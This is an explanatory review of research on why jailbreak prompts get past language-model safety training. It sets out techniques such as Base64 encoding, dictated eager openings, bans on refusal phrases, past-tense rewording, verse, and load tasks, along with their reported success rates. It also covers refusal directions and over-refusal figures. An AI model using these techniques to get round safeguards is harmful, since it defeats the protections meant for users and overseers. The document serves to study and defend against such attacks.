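# Why jailbreak prompts work: capacity exhaustion and mismatched generalization

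## What is a jailbreak, and what needs explaining?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly. Developers train language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT circulated on social media from its first release, and developers have trained their models against them ever since. In the more exact definition given in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an attacker replaces a request P that the model refuses with a modified prompt P′, and succeeds if the response is on topic for P. The attacker uses an ordinary chat window and can neither see nor change the model's internals.

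Companies often add further protection around a model, such as separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes these as layers built around the core model. Explanations of why jailbreaks work mostly concern the core model and what it learned in training.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so each token in the answer depends on all the tokens before it.

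The model acquires this ability in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, published the whole training process for its Olmo 3 family of models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the model can handle.

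A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is not the same as answering people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) described one way to train a model to answer, in which people compared the model's outputs and training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. Developers now commonly work in three steps. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model example conversations to imitate, preference tuning shows it better and worse answers to the same prompt, and reinforcement learning has it produce answers and strengthens those that score well. *WildTrace* (2026) applied these steps to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, using 2.15 million examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement-learning samples. Even at a thousand tokens each, the 2.15 million examples would total less than 0.05% of the pretraining text.

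Safety training is the part of this fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, and it takes the same form as the rest. The standard fine-tuning set in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) contains 10,000 records, half built on safety prompts and half on general ones. Another model writes the target responses, with instructions to refuse the unsafe requests clearly and answer the general ones helpfully. In the preference step of *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the model samples three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each benign one, and a special instruction makes it produce an additional refusal.

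This procedure adjusts the same numerical parameters that produce all the model's other text, until a refusal becomes the likely continuation after prompts that resemble the harmful examples. It doesn't install a list of forbidden topics or a checkpoint that every request must pass. The training process determines what counts as resemblance, and it can settle on the wrong feature. For example, the safety data in *How I Aligned Your Model* would have paired short task requests almost only with refusals if the researchers hadn't added short harmless requests.

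*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on harmful prompts alone refused 32–36% of plain harmless prompts and 74–84% of harmless prompts phrased like jailbreaks. Adding an equal number of adversarially phrased harmless prompts to the training data lowered those figures to 14–17% and 30–51%. Successful attacks rose modestly, from 2.1% to 5.1% in the better of the two variants. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency whose boundaries depend on the training data, since a fixed rule against harmful content would not block harmless requests or change with the mixture of examples.

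### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of moderate size. At every token position the model holds a long list of numbers, called activations. Each layer reads these numbers and adds its output to them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Within each layer, attention lets one position draw information from earlier positions, so that the position of a pronoun, for example, can receive information about the noun it stands for. A second operation then transforms the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the activations at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

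A model has a fixed number of layers, so a hard question that demands an immediate one-word answer passes through no more layers than an easy one. The model can get around this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text before its answer. Each extra token brings another pass through the layers, and later tokens can attend to the results of earlier passes. Ettinger and colleagues trained one version of Olmo 3 to write such reasoning and another to answer directly.

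A probe is one of two common tools for studying refusal inside a model. It is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to read a property from the model's activations. To build one for harmfulness, they run the model on prompts already labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations and fit the classifier to the labels. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about harm in an easily extracted form, but the model may not use that information.

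The other tool is the refusal direction, a direction in the activations whose strength tracks, and can control, whether the model refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. The usual way to compute it is to record the activations at a fixed token position for a few dozen harmful and a few dozen harmless prompts, average each group and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a vector *r*. If *x* is the model's activation vector at some point, the product *x*·*r* measures how strongly the direction is present. Researchers can then intervene in two ways:

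- replacing *x* with *x* − (*x*·*r*)*r* removes the direction, and the model refuses harmful requests less;
- replacing *x* with *x* + α*r*, for a positive number α, strengthens it, and the model begins to refuse harmless requests too.

A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026), computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which covered safety refusals as well as requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect of making the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. When the safety direction was removed, the model still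 refused roughly 30–50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), the number of directions that control refusal is unsettled. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) also gives evidence that activations can represent a request as harmful even when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal.

### Counting successes

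The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a list of keywords, another language model or a person. A keyword judge counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A model judge classifies responses by whether they answer the harmful request. Human judges do the same, but they are slow and expensive. Their judgments are the standard for the other two methods.

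An invented example shows how much the resulting numbers can differ. Suppose an attacker tries one jailbreak on 100 harmful requests. Sixty responses contain a refusal phrase, 25 contain none but are off-topic or incoherent, and 15 answer the request. Suppose also that the model judge correctly labels 14 of the 15 answers as successes and wrongly labels 8 of the other 85 responses as successes.

| Judge and number of attempts | Calculation | Attack success rate |
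|---|---|---|
| Keyword judge, one attempt | 100 − 60 | 40% |
| Model judge, one attempt | 14 + 8 | 22% |
| Human judges, one attempt | 15 | 15% |
| Human judges, any success in ten attempts | 1 − 0.85¹⁰ | 80% |

The last row assumes that every request has a 15% chance of success on each attempt. If 15 of the requests always succeeded and the other 85 never did, the success rate after ten attempts would still be 15%.

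Published results diverge just as widely. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-8B, a small open model of that year, with an attack that rewords requests in the past tense. The attack's success rate was 43% by their keyword judge and 6% by their model judge. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automated judges with human labels. In one of the two test sets, only 73 of the 330 responses were labeled successful jailbreaks by humans, although none was an explicit refusal. The most accurate judge, JADES, wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed jailbreaks in that set as successes. About a third of the responses that the JailbreakBench judge counted as successes were failures by the human labels.

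The errors need not cancel out. In a check of 97 responses in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), the model judge departed from the human consensus five times, and each time it had counted a safe response as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the effect as a formula. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts, then

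expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's mistakes raise the measured rate for one model and lower it for the other, the results can be 60% and 46%.

The number of attempts can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the choice of judge does. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, but the first score was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 tries would produce at least one success about 98% of the time.

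This matters for prompts that encode the request or add tasks, because they may simply confuse the model. Wei and colleagues labeled responses "unclear" if they neither refused nor addressed the request, including when the model had not understood the prompt. A keyword judge would count most of these confused responses as successful jailbreaks.

### The puzzle

Some jailbreaks still need explaining after the miscounted cases are set aside. Wei and colleagues asked Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, which tools one would need to cut down a stop sign, and it refused. It answered when they put the same question in Base64, a standard scheme for writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, which the model must decode before it can understand the request. Dong and colleagues left the request readable but put a load task before it, a harmless exercise in looking up characters in a table, meant only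 to occupy the model. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate against Llama3-8B rose from 1% to 64%, as scored by their model judge. In both cases the model had to understand the request to answer it, yet it had refused such requests when they came alone and in plain words.

Wei and colleagues explain the encoded case as mismatched generalization, in which the model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not cover. The model learned to read Base64 during pretraining, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests in Base64, so the model never learned to refuse them in that form.

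Dong and colleagues attribute jailbreaks to capacity exhaustion. On this view, judging whether a request is safe takes computation, and the other work in the prompt uses up the computation needed for that judgement. The model has learned to refuse the request but is too heavily loaded to do so.

(Wei and colleagues also describe competing objectives, in which a prompt sets the aim of following instructions or continuing text against the aim of refusing. That fits a prompt that dictates the opening words of the answer better than it fits a cipher.)

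The two explanations are hard to tell apart from a prompt alone, because unusual prompts are often demanding to process too. Wei and colleagues list distractor instructions, a string of unrelated requests around the harmful one, among the inputs that safety training fails to cover. Giarrusso and colleagues classify the same technique as cognitive overload and put encodings in a separate family.

The two explanations lead to different practical advice, though. If the model runs out of capacity, developers should give the safety judgement more computation, for example by having the model reason before it answers or by checking the request separately from the rest of the prompt. If the safety training was too narrow, they should train refusal on a wider range of inputs, including encoded and crowded prompts. Extra computation alone will not make a model refuse harmful requests in Base64 if it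 never learned to connect refusal with Base64. Wider training does not add layers to the model, but it might teach the model to make the same judgement with less computation.

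## What does mismatched generalization claim?

According to the mismatched generalization explanation, jailbreaks work because pretraining is broader than safety training. Wei and colleagues argue that training to follow instructions carries over to many of the abilities a model learns in pretraining, such as reading a cipher or imitating a particular website's style, but refusal doesn't carry over as far. A jailbreak can therefore put a harmful request in a form that the model can follow but hasn't learned to refuse.

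A jailbreak of this kind has to differ enough from the safety examples that the model doesn't refuse, but still be readable enough for the model to give a useful answer.

The Base64 request is Wei and colleagues' main example. They could not check whether safety training had left out such inputs, because the companies kept their training details private.

Wei and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on 32 harmful requests. When both the request and the answer had to be in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 11 requests and Claude v1.3 with 12. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with three and Claude with none. When only the answer was encoded, GPT-4 complied with two and Claude with one. They conclude that encoding the input matters more than encoding the output, but these counts are too close to show that. It is much clearer that encoding both works better than encoding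 either alone. They suggest that an encoded answer helps because the words a model has already written influence whether it goes on to refuse.

Even against the full attack, GPT-4 refused 21 of the 32 requests and Claude refused 18. Refusal had therefore carried over to Base64 to a considerable extent, though less fully than understanding had.

### Competing objectives

In the other failure mode that Wei and colleagues describe, a prompt makes refusal conflict with the model's other aims. This can happen even with inputs that safety training covers. One attack tells the model to begin its answer with an eager opening. Instruction training favours obeying this harmless-looking demand, and a refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text, so the model tends to continue with the harmful answer. Another attack forbids the phrases that models usually use to refuse.

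Wei and colleagues checked that the content of these instructions mattered. When they replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, the success rate against GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules about phrasing, so that the prompt invited apologies and disclaimers, the rate fell from 25% to zero. The reversed rules are about as long as the originals and take a similar amount of work to follow, so that work alone can't explain why the originals succeeded.

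They trace the conflict to the quantity that training maximises. In the method that OpenAI described in 2022, it has roughly this form, where β and γ are weights:

reward for preferred answers − β × divergence from the earlier model + γ × fit to pretraining text

The last two terms keep the model from losing its general abilities. They also mean that training trades safety off against other aims from the start.

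In the Base64 case, safety training gives the model little or no push towards refusal. With the dictated opening, it does push the model to refuse, but a stronger push overcomes it. A wider range of safety examples might therefore fix the Base64 problem, whereas Wei and colleagues suspect that fully fixing competing objectives would require developers to bring human values into pretraining. Researchers still sort attacks into these two types, as in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026).

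### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their main set of 32 requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing, so the companies could already have trained against them. The researchers labelled every response themselves. The table gives success rates for some of the methods on these models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced.

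| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the plain request) | 3% | 0% |
| Dictated opening | 22% | 0% |
| Ban on refusal phrases | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| All three of these attacks together | 56% | 66% |
| The same, with rules about style | 69% | 84% |
| The same, with a website format as well | 94% | 81% |

Each of the 32 requests succeeded against each model with at least one method. To check whether the attacks also worked on other requests, the researchers tried the best three on 317 new ones, written by GPT-4, that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude.

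Claude's results show how narrow a fix can be. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. Of the four popular role-play prompts they took from a jailbreak-sharing site, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked on 9% of requests. Claude even refused a harmless question inside such a prompt. But it remained vulnerable to Base64 and to the combinations, as we would expect if safety training protects mainly against the kinds of input it contains.

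The combinations are poor evidence for mismatched generalization specifically, because they mix an unfamiliar encoding with instructions that compete with refusal and also give the model more to do.

### Why scale alone would not help

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data will not remove either failure mode. Competing objectives come from what the training optimises, which stays the same at any size. Mismatched generalization may get worse, because each new ability gives users another way to write a harmful request. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave an unclear response to 91% of the Base64 requests, while GPT-4 could read them and answered a third. GPT-4 mostly failed with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, but they suggested that GPT-4's successor might be able to read it.

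Scaling up models also reduced some of the weaknesses they measured. The most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and on 75% with GPT-4. They therefore argue that scale moves the gap between what a model understands and what it refuses, and may widen it, unless developers extend safety training to match.

They therefore call for safety-capability parity, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode Base64 will not recognise a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers may struggle as well. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) offers a mathematical counterpart by constructing language models for which no efficient filter can tell adversarial prompts from harmless ones. The result shows that such models can exist, but not that current chat models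 are among them.

Even if a safety mechanism understands requests as well as the model does, it must also use that understanding to decide whether to refuse. GPT-4 could read the Base64 requests, yet it answered them instead of refusing.

### Rewordings that add almost no work

Ciphers are an awkward test case because they are both unfamiliar and laborious. The past tense is a better one because it comes close to being unfamiliar without being laborious. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request on each of eight models and counted a success if any rewording got a harmful answer.

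With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% after 20 attempts. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet it rose from 0% to 53%, and against Llama-3 8B from 0% to 27%. Allowing 20 attempts inflates these figures, but a single attempt succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o. With Llama-3 70B, a stricter judge, the rate after 20 attempts was 65%.

Future-tense rewordings were less successful than past-tense ones, reaching 61% with GPT-4o, 25% with GPT-3.5 Turbo (against 74% for the past tense) and only 5% with Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the safety data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that the models may treat questions about history as more innocent.

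Capacity exhaustion does not easily explain these results. A past-tense question is about as long as the original, needs no decoding and comes with no second task. A model with enough computation to judge the request in the present tense should have enough to judge it in the past tense. The future-tense version changes the wording to a similar degree, so the effort of handling a reworded question does not explain the difference between the tenses. The study does not rule out capacity exhaustion as an explanation limited to crowded or encoded prompts. But if refusal can fail this often without added load, a high success rate for a demanding prompt is not in itself evidence of overload.

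The rewording does alter the meaning a little, since a question about how people once did something could be a genuine question about history. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this in OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which reason before they answer. In successful attacks, the summary of the reasoning often acknowledged that the request might be harmful, and the model then answered because the question was historical. It had considered the danger and drawn the line in the wrong place. (The attack reached 78% with o1-preview, though many of the answers were too general to be of much use.)

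The study's fine-tuning experiment tests the explanation more directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 requests, paired each with a refusal, and mixed them with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each mixture and tested each resulting model on the other 50 requests. They also measured how often each model refused 100 borderline but harmless requests on similar topics.

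| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples were enough to make the model refuse past-tense requests it had not seen, as mismatched generalization predicts. However, given the last column, part of the improvement may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. The study does not include a comparison with the same number of present-tense refusals, which would have shown how much the tense of the examples mattered.

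The repair worked less well when Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGuard*, repeated it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Past-tense attacks initially succeeded on 28–51% of requests. With 5% refusals in the fine-tuning data, the attacks' success rate fell to zero for Gemma-2 but only from 51% to 47% for Qwen2.5. Gemma-2's score on a general knowledge test also dropped from 72% to 43%. With 30% refusals, attacks succeeded on at most 8% of requests, but all four models refused at least 80% of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke needless refusals. Examples of the missing kind restore refusal, but these models didn't easily learn to refuse only harmful requests.

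Newer models have a similar weakness with verse. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Twenty human-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. The researchers then had a model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety benchmark into verse with one fixed instruction, and these succeeded about 43% of the time. The increase over the prose versions is less certain, since the abstract gives it as up to 18 times and the introduction as up to three.

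The group's follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), attributes the effect to mismatched generalization. The poems are weaker evidence for this than past-tense prompts, though, because a poem expresses the request through metaphor and imagery, which the model has to interpret. A supporter of capacity exhaustion could argue that this extra work explains the effect.

### The same content in a different structure

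In all these comparisons, it matters a great deal whether the two versions of a request ask for the same thing. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) treat two inputs as equivalent if they convey the same core meaning and are equally harmful. They define a system as safe across a given change of structure, such as translation or splitting a message into several, if a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to the equivalent input.

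The test used 4,136 harmful instructions, each written in six versions for text conversations, and another 500, each written in 13 versions that mixed text and images. The models all date from before 2025. On average, attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time in a single message and 24.1% when spread over several messages. The gap was wider for images, where attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time with the text in one image and 28.4% with it spread over several.

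The differences between formats are larger in some individual models than in the averages. Of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when spread over several messages and 8.3% only in a single message. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 3% of the instructions when they were plain text and 72% when they were text in a single image. Models vary from one run to the next, so some attacks would succeed in just one format by chance, but chance is unlikely to produce gaps this large.

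However, prompts with the same meaning can require different amounts of work from the model. Reading text from a picture is an extra step, and the text conversations also involved ciphers or answers in Welsh or Tamil. The study is therefore good evidence that safety depends on form as well as content, but weaker evidence about why.

The defence that Broomfield and colleagues propose also fits both explanations. Their system first has the model rewrite a prompt and its images as a plain English instruction, then checks whether the model refuses that instruction. If it does, the user receives the refusal. This cut the success rate of the two image attacks that had worked best against GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, while wrongful refusals rose only from 13% to 17%. Mismatched generalization explains the improvement well, since the rewriting puts the request into a form that safety training covers. But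 capacity exhaustion would also explain it, since the model finishes the decoding before it judges the request.

### Combined attacks on gpt-oss-20b

Some researchers draw on both explanations. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) attacked gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons about safety before it answers. They combined a table that contrasts good and bad responses, an expert role for the model, and a demand that it rate its confidence in its own answer. They prepared 70 prompts, ten in each of seven harm categories.

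| Elements in the prompt | Categories with a success | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 7 | 14.3% |
| Table and role | 2 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Role and self-rating | 3 of 7 | 42.9% |
| Table and self-rating | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |
| All three | 5 of 7 | 71.4% |

Shida and colleagues present the result as support for mismatched generalization, arguing that the model had learned to handle each element but not their combination. They also give the capacity account when they write that the combination saturates the model's "cognitive resources" and that the self-rating takes resources away from the safety judgement.

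Their experiment can't separate the effects of capacity exhaustion and mismatched generalization, because every element they add makes the prompt both less familiar and more demanding, and they measured neither property. They could, for instance, have replaced the self-rating with a harmless task of similar difficulty in a familiar format, or kept the self-rating's form and varied its difficulty. The contrast table also gives the model an educational pretext for producing harmful text, which adds competing objectives as another possible explanation.

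The reported rates also rest on only seven categories. Each rate is the share of categories in which an attack succeeded, so a single category changes it by 14 percentage points. Adding the expert role to a prompt that already had the table and self-rating made the prompt longer and more complicated but didn't change the rate. The number of elements in a prompt therefore doesn't predict success, whether one treats it as a measure of load or of unfamiliarity.

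### Can the explanation be wrong?

A more basic objection is that "out of distribution" can explain any jailbreak after the fact. If the model answers a harmful request, the input must have been outside its safety training, and if it refuses, the training must have generalised. No result could count against the explanation unless someone independently measured how far the input was from the training data. Wei and colleagues concede that they had only indirect confirmation because the models they studied were proprietary.

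Broomfield and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69% of harmless instructions that came in unusual visual forms. They suggest that ciphers appear more often in safety training than in pretraining, which would make the model too suspicious of them. When a model instead answers harmful requests written in cipher, the usual explanation is that its safety training contained too few ciphers. Each explanation could be true of a different model, but without the training data both are guesses.

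It is also unclear what distance should mean. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite studies in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages. A translated request may share almost no words with the original, whereas a past-tense version shares most of them, so distance measured by wording would wrongly predict that refusal training carries over better to the past tense than to other languages. Andriushchenko and Flammarion propose that the relevant distance is between the model's activations, which would be close for a sentence and its translation but further apart for the past and present tense. This would make the explanation testable, but they did not measure these distances.

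Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, did measure activations, for the related purpose of predicting whether jailbreaks transfer between models. They tested 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts, made by applying 33 methods to 313 harmful requests. To compare two models, they ran both on the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checked how often the same prompts had the most similar activations in each. The more similar two models were by this measure, the better a prompt's strength against one predicted its success against the other. When they trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, the two became more similar, and jailbreaks developed on the imitator worked better against the original.

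Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely a failure of safety training to generalize. Their measure is useful because it doesn't depend on whether any attack succeeds, but it compares models with each other rather than prompts with safety data. If two models represent text similarly, safety training may well miss the same inputs in both, so the finding is also compatible with mismatched generalization.

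A direct test would need a model with public safety data, such as Olmo 3. Researchers could count the harmful requests in the past, present and future tense in that data, then predict which tense would get past the model's refusals before running the attacks. If past-tense requests were common in the data and still succeeded more often than the others, a lack of past-tense examples could not explain their success.

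## What does capacity exhaustion claim, and how could it be tested?

According to the capacity exhaustion explanation, a jailbreak works because the other work in the prompt temporarily leaves the model too little computation to judge whether the request is safe. If so, the same model should refuse the same request, in the same form, once that other work is removed.

### From cognitive load to computational overload

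The idea comes from cognitive load theory in psychology. John Sweller argued in 1988 that people can hold only a limited amount of information in working memory, and that they learn and reason worse when a task exceeds the limit. *Cognitive Overload* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the theory to language models and described three kinds of prompt as overloading: harmful questions in languages other than English, questions with the sensitive words replaced by milder ones, and questions that make the model reason backwards from an acquittal to what the accused might have done.

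None of these prompts contains a separate load task, and Xu and colleagues did not measure how much work any of them took. Several of their results fit other explanations better. Most of the models answered more harmful questions as the language's word order became less like English, but safety training probably also covers such languages less well. When a harmless question in another language came before a harmful one in English, the models mostly refused, although they still had to switch languages. Plain paraphrases generally didn't help the attacker, but replacing the sensitive words did. Xu and colleagues suspected that some models recognize harmful requests mainly by such words, which would be a failure to generalize.

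The acquittal prompt has been described as a case of competing objectives that creates overload. It raised the share of ChatGPT responses without a refusal phrase from 0% to 88%, but with the smallest Llama 2 model, the share rose only to 5%.

Xu and colleagues also based defences on the theory. Worked examples reduce the load on students, so they put one or two examples of refused requests in the prompt. Two examples cut ChatGPT's rate from 88% to 43%. With the small open model Vicuna-7B, two examples cut the rate from 50% to 36%, but a written reminder to consider safety raised it to 74%. Even where the examples worked, they may have shown the model what to refuse without reducing its load.

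Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, took more from the theory, adopting its distinction between intrinsic load (from the difficulty of the task), extraneous load (from irrelevant material) and germane load (the effort of learning itself). They also adapted the dual-task method, in which psychologists give a person two tasks and measure how much performance on one suffers as the other gets harder. In their version, a model completes load tasks before it reaches the question of interest.

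They argue that under heavy load the model falls back on knowledge from pretraining because this takes less effort than applying its safety training. But they also attribute this result to mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Their attack prompts disguised the harmful question with extra markup at every level of load, so the added load always came with an unfamiliar format.

Huang, Li and Tang (2024) explicitly put forward a "computational overload" hypothesis in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*. Their attack teaches the model an invented code within the prompt, so the model has to translate the code, work out an answer and judge whether the request is safe, all at once. They propose that a sufficiently complex code takes up so much of the model's limited computation that the model does worse at the other tasks, including the safety judgement. They present this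 as a departure from mismatched generalization.

Dong and colleagues make the narrower claim that the work added by their load tasks keeps the safety mechanisms from activating but has very little effect on harmless tasks. If Huang and colleagues are right, overload should instead make the model worse at many things. The narrower claim needs an additional reason why a shortage of computation would affect refusal so much more than anything else.

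Researchers have since extended the idea to models that read images. *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak* (2026) proposes that the effort of transcribing blurred or partly covered text suppresses the model's safety judgement. *StructBreak* (2026), which also cites Sweller, hides requests in diagrams of linked facts and attributes the attack's success to "structural cognitive overload". Two of its findings fit that explanation poorly. Among six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, those that were better at reasoning about graphs were more vulnerable, although we might expect the diagrams to tax them less. The diagrams also produced activations in unusual regions compared with ordinary harmful prompts, as we would expect from mismatched generalization.

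### Where the analogy with people is weak

Upadhayay and colleagues compare a transformer's context window, the maximum length of text it can handle, to human working memory. People forget what they cannot keep in working memory, but as long as the whole text fits in the context window, a transformer can attend to every earlier token in the prompt each time it produces a new one.

Transformers also differ from people in that their computation grows with the length of the input. Someone who does mental arithmetic while listening to a conversation has to divide a limited effort between the two. In a transformer, each additional token gets its own pass through all the layers, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens receives ten times as many passes as a prompt of 200. Because the added work does not draw on a fixed total, anyone who claims that it exhausts the model has to say which resource runs out.

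Load is also hard to measure. Upadhayay and colleagues concede that they cannot quantify a task's load, because they don't know what the model learned in training. They mostly infer it from how much worse the model does on the other task. But if worse performance is the only evidence of load, it is circular to explain the performance by load. Explanations based on mismatched generalization can have the same problem.

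They tried two other measures. First, they counted the irrelevant tokens that the model writes before its answer. This count doesn't depend on performance, but a long list of numbers may be easier to write than a short calculation. They also had two language models rate the load of each task, and the two largely agreed about intrinsic load but not about extraneous load. In their follow-up, *Working Memory Attack on LLMs*, they count irrelevant tokens again and acknowledge that models, unlike people, don't store what they learn from a prompt, because a model's parameters don't change while it answers.

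Cognitive load theory is contested even for people. Adapala (2025), in *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models*, lists the main criticisms: psychologists lack reliable scales for telling the kinds of load apart, the loads may not simply add together, and the theory can be stretched to explain any result after the fact. Adapala still finds the theory useful for language models, but defines one form of overload by a measurable quantity, the share of the model's attention that goes to irrelevant text.

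### Four meanings of capacity

"Capacity" can refer to at least four different things in a transformer, and they run short under different conditions.

A model with 32 layers can carry out at most 32 layers' worth of dependent steps before it produces the next token. Suppose it needs 10 layers to decode a request and another 10 to recognise the harm, and the result must be ready by layer 24 to affect that token. The model would recognise the harm in time, at layer 20. If a harder code took 16 layers to decode, the model would recognise the harm at layer 26, too late to affect that token.

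An encoding could plausibly interfere with the safety judgement in this way, because that judgement depends on the decoded text. The explanation is less plausible for an unrelated load task, because the model still has 32 layers at every position, however much text came before, and it doesn't need the task's result to recognise a plainly worded request. The limit also applies to each token separately, so a model that first writes out the decoded request can judge it in later passes.

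**Attention shared among tokens.** Each attention operation gives every available token a score *s* and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*

If one token gets more attention weight, the others together must get less. Suppose a request contains 20 tokens that reveal its harmful purpose. If every token had the same attention score, which need not be the case, those 20 would receive 10% of the attention in a prompt with 180 other tokens and 1% in a prompt with 1,980 others.

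| Weight of each harmful token, relative to each other token | Combined share with 180 others | Combined share with 1,980 others |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 1% |
| 10 times | 53% | 9% |
| 110 times | 92% | 53% |

If each harmful token has ten times the weight of an ordinary token, the harmful tokens receive almost as large a share in the long prompt as they did in the short one with equal weights. To keep a 53% share in the long prompt, each would need 110 times the weight. Weights depend exponentially on scores, so the gap between scores only has to grow from about 2.3 to about 4.7.

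Dilution therefore depends on what the model has learned to attend to, and the architecture does not force it at these lengths. A long enough text would eventually dilute the request, because any particular model has a largest gap it can produce between attention scores. A small share of attention isn't necessarily a problem either, because each layer has many attention operations, and one that specialises in harmful content could pass on a strong signal even if the others mostly attend to the load task.

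The position of the load task also matters. Tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so a load task placed after the request doesn't change the activations at the request's own tokens. If those activations already represent the request as harmful, the model only has to retrieve that information at later tokens. A load task placed before the request can interfere earlier, while the model is processing the request.

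**Information held in activations.** The list of activations at each position has a fixed length, so properties the model stores there can interfere with one another. If the list has 4,096 numbers and each property has its own random direction, two directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 1.6%. If 100 other properties are present at equal strength, their combined interference when the model reads one property is typically √(100/4096), or about 16% of that property's strength. With 1,000 others, it is about 49%.

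This kind of crowding could blur a representation of harmfulness, but training can make the important directions overlap less than random ones. Each position also has its own list, so a load task elsewhere in the prompt crowds that list only if attention copies the task's contents there.

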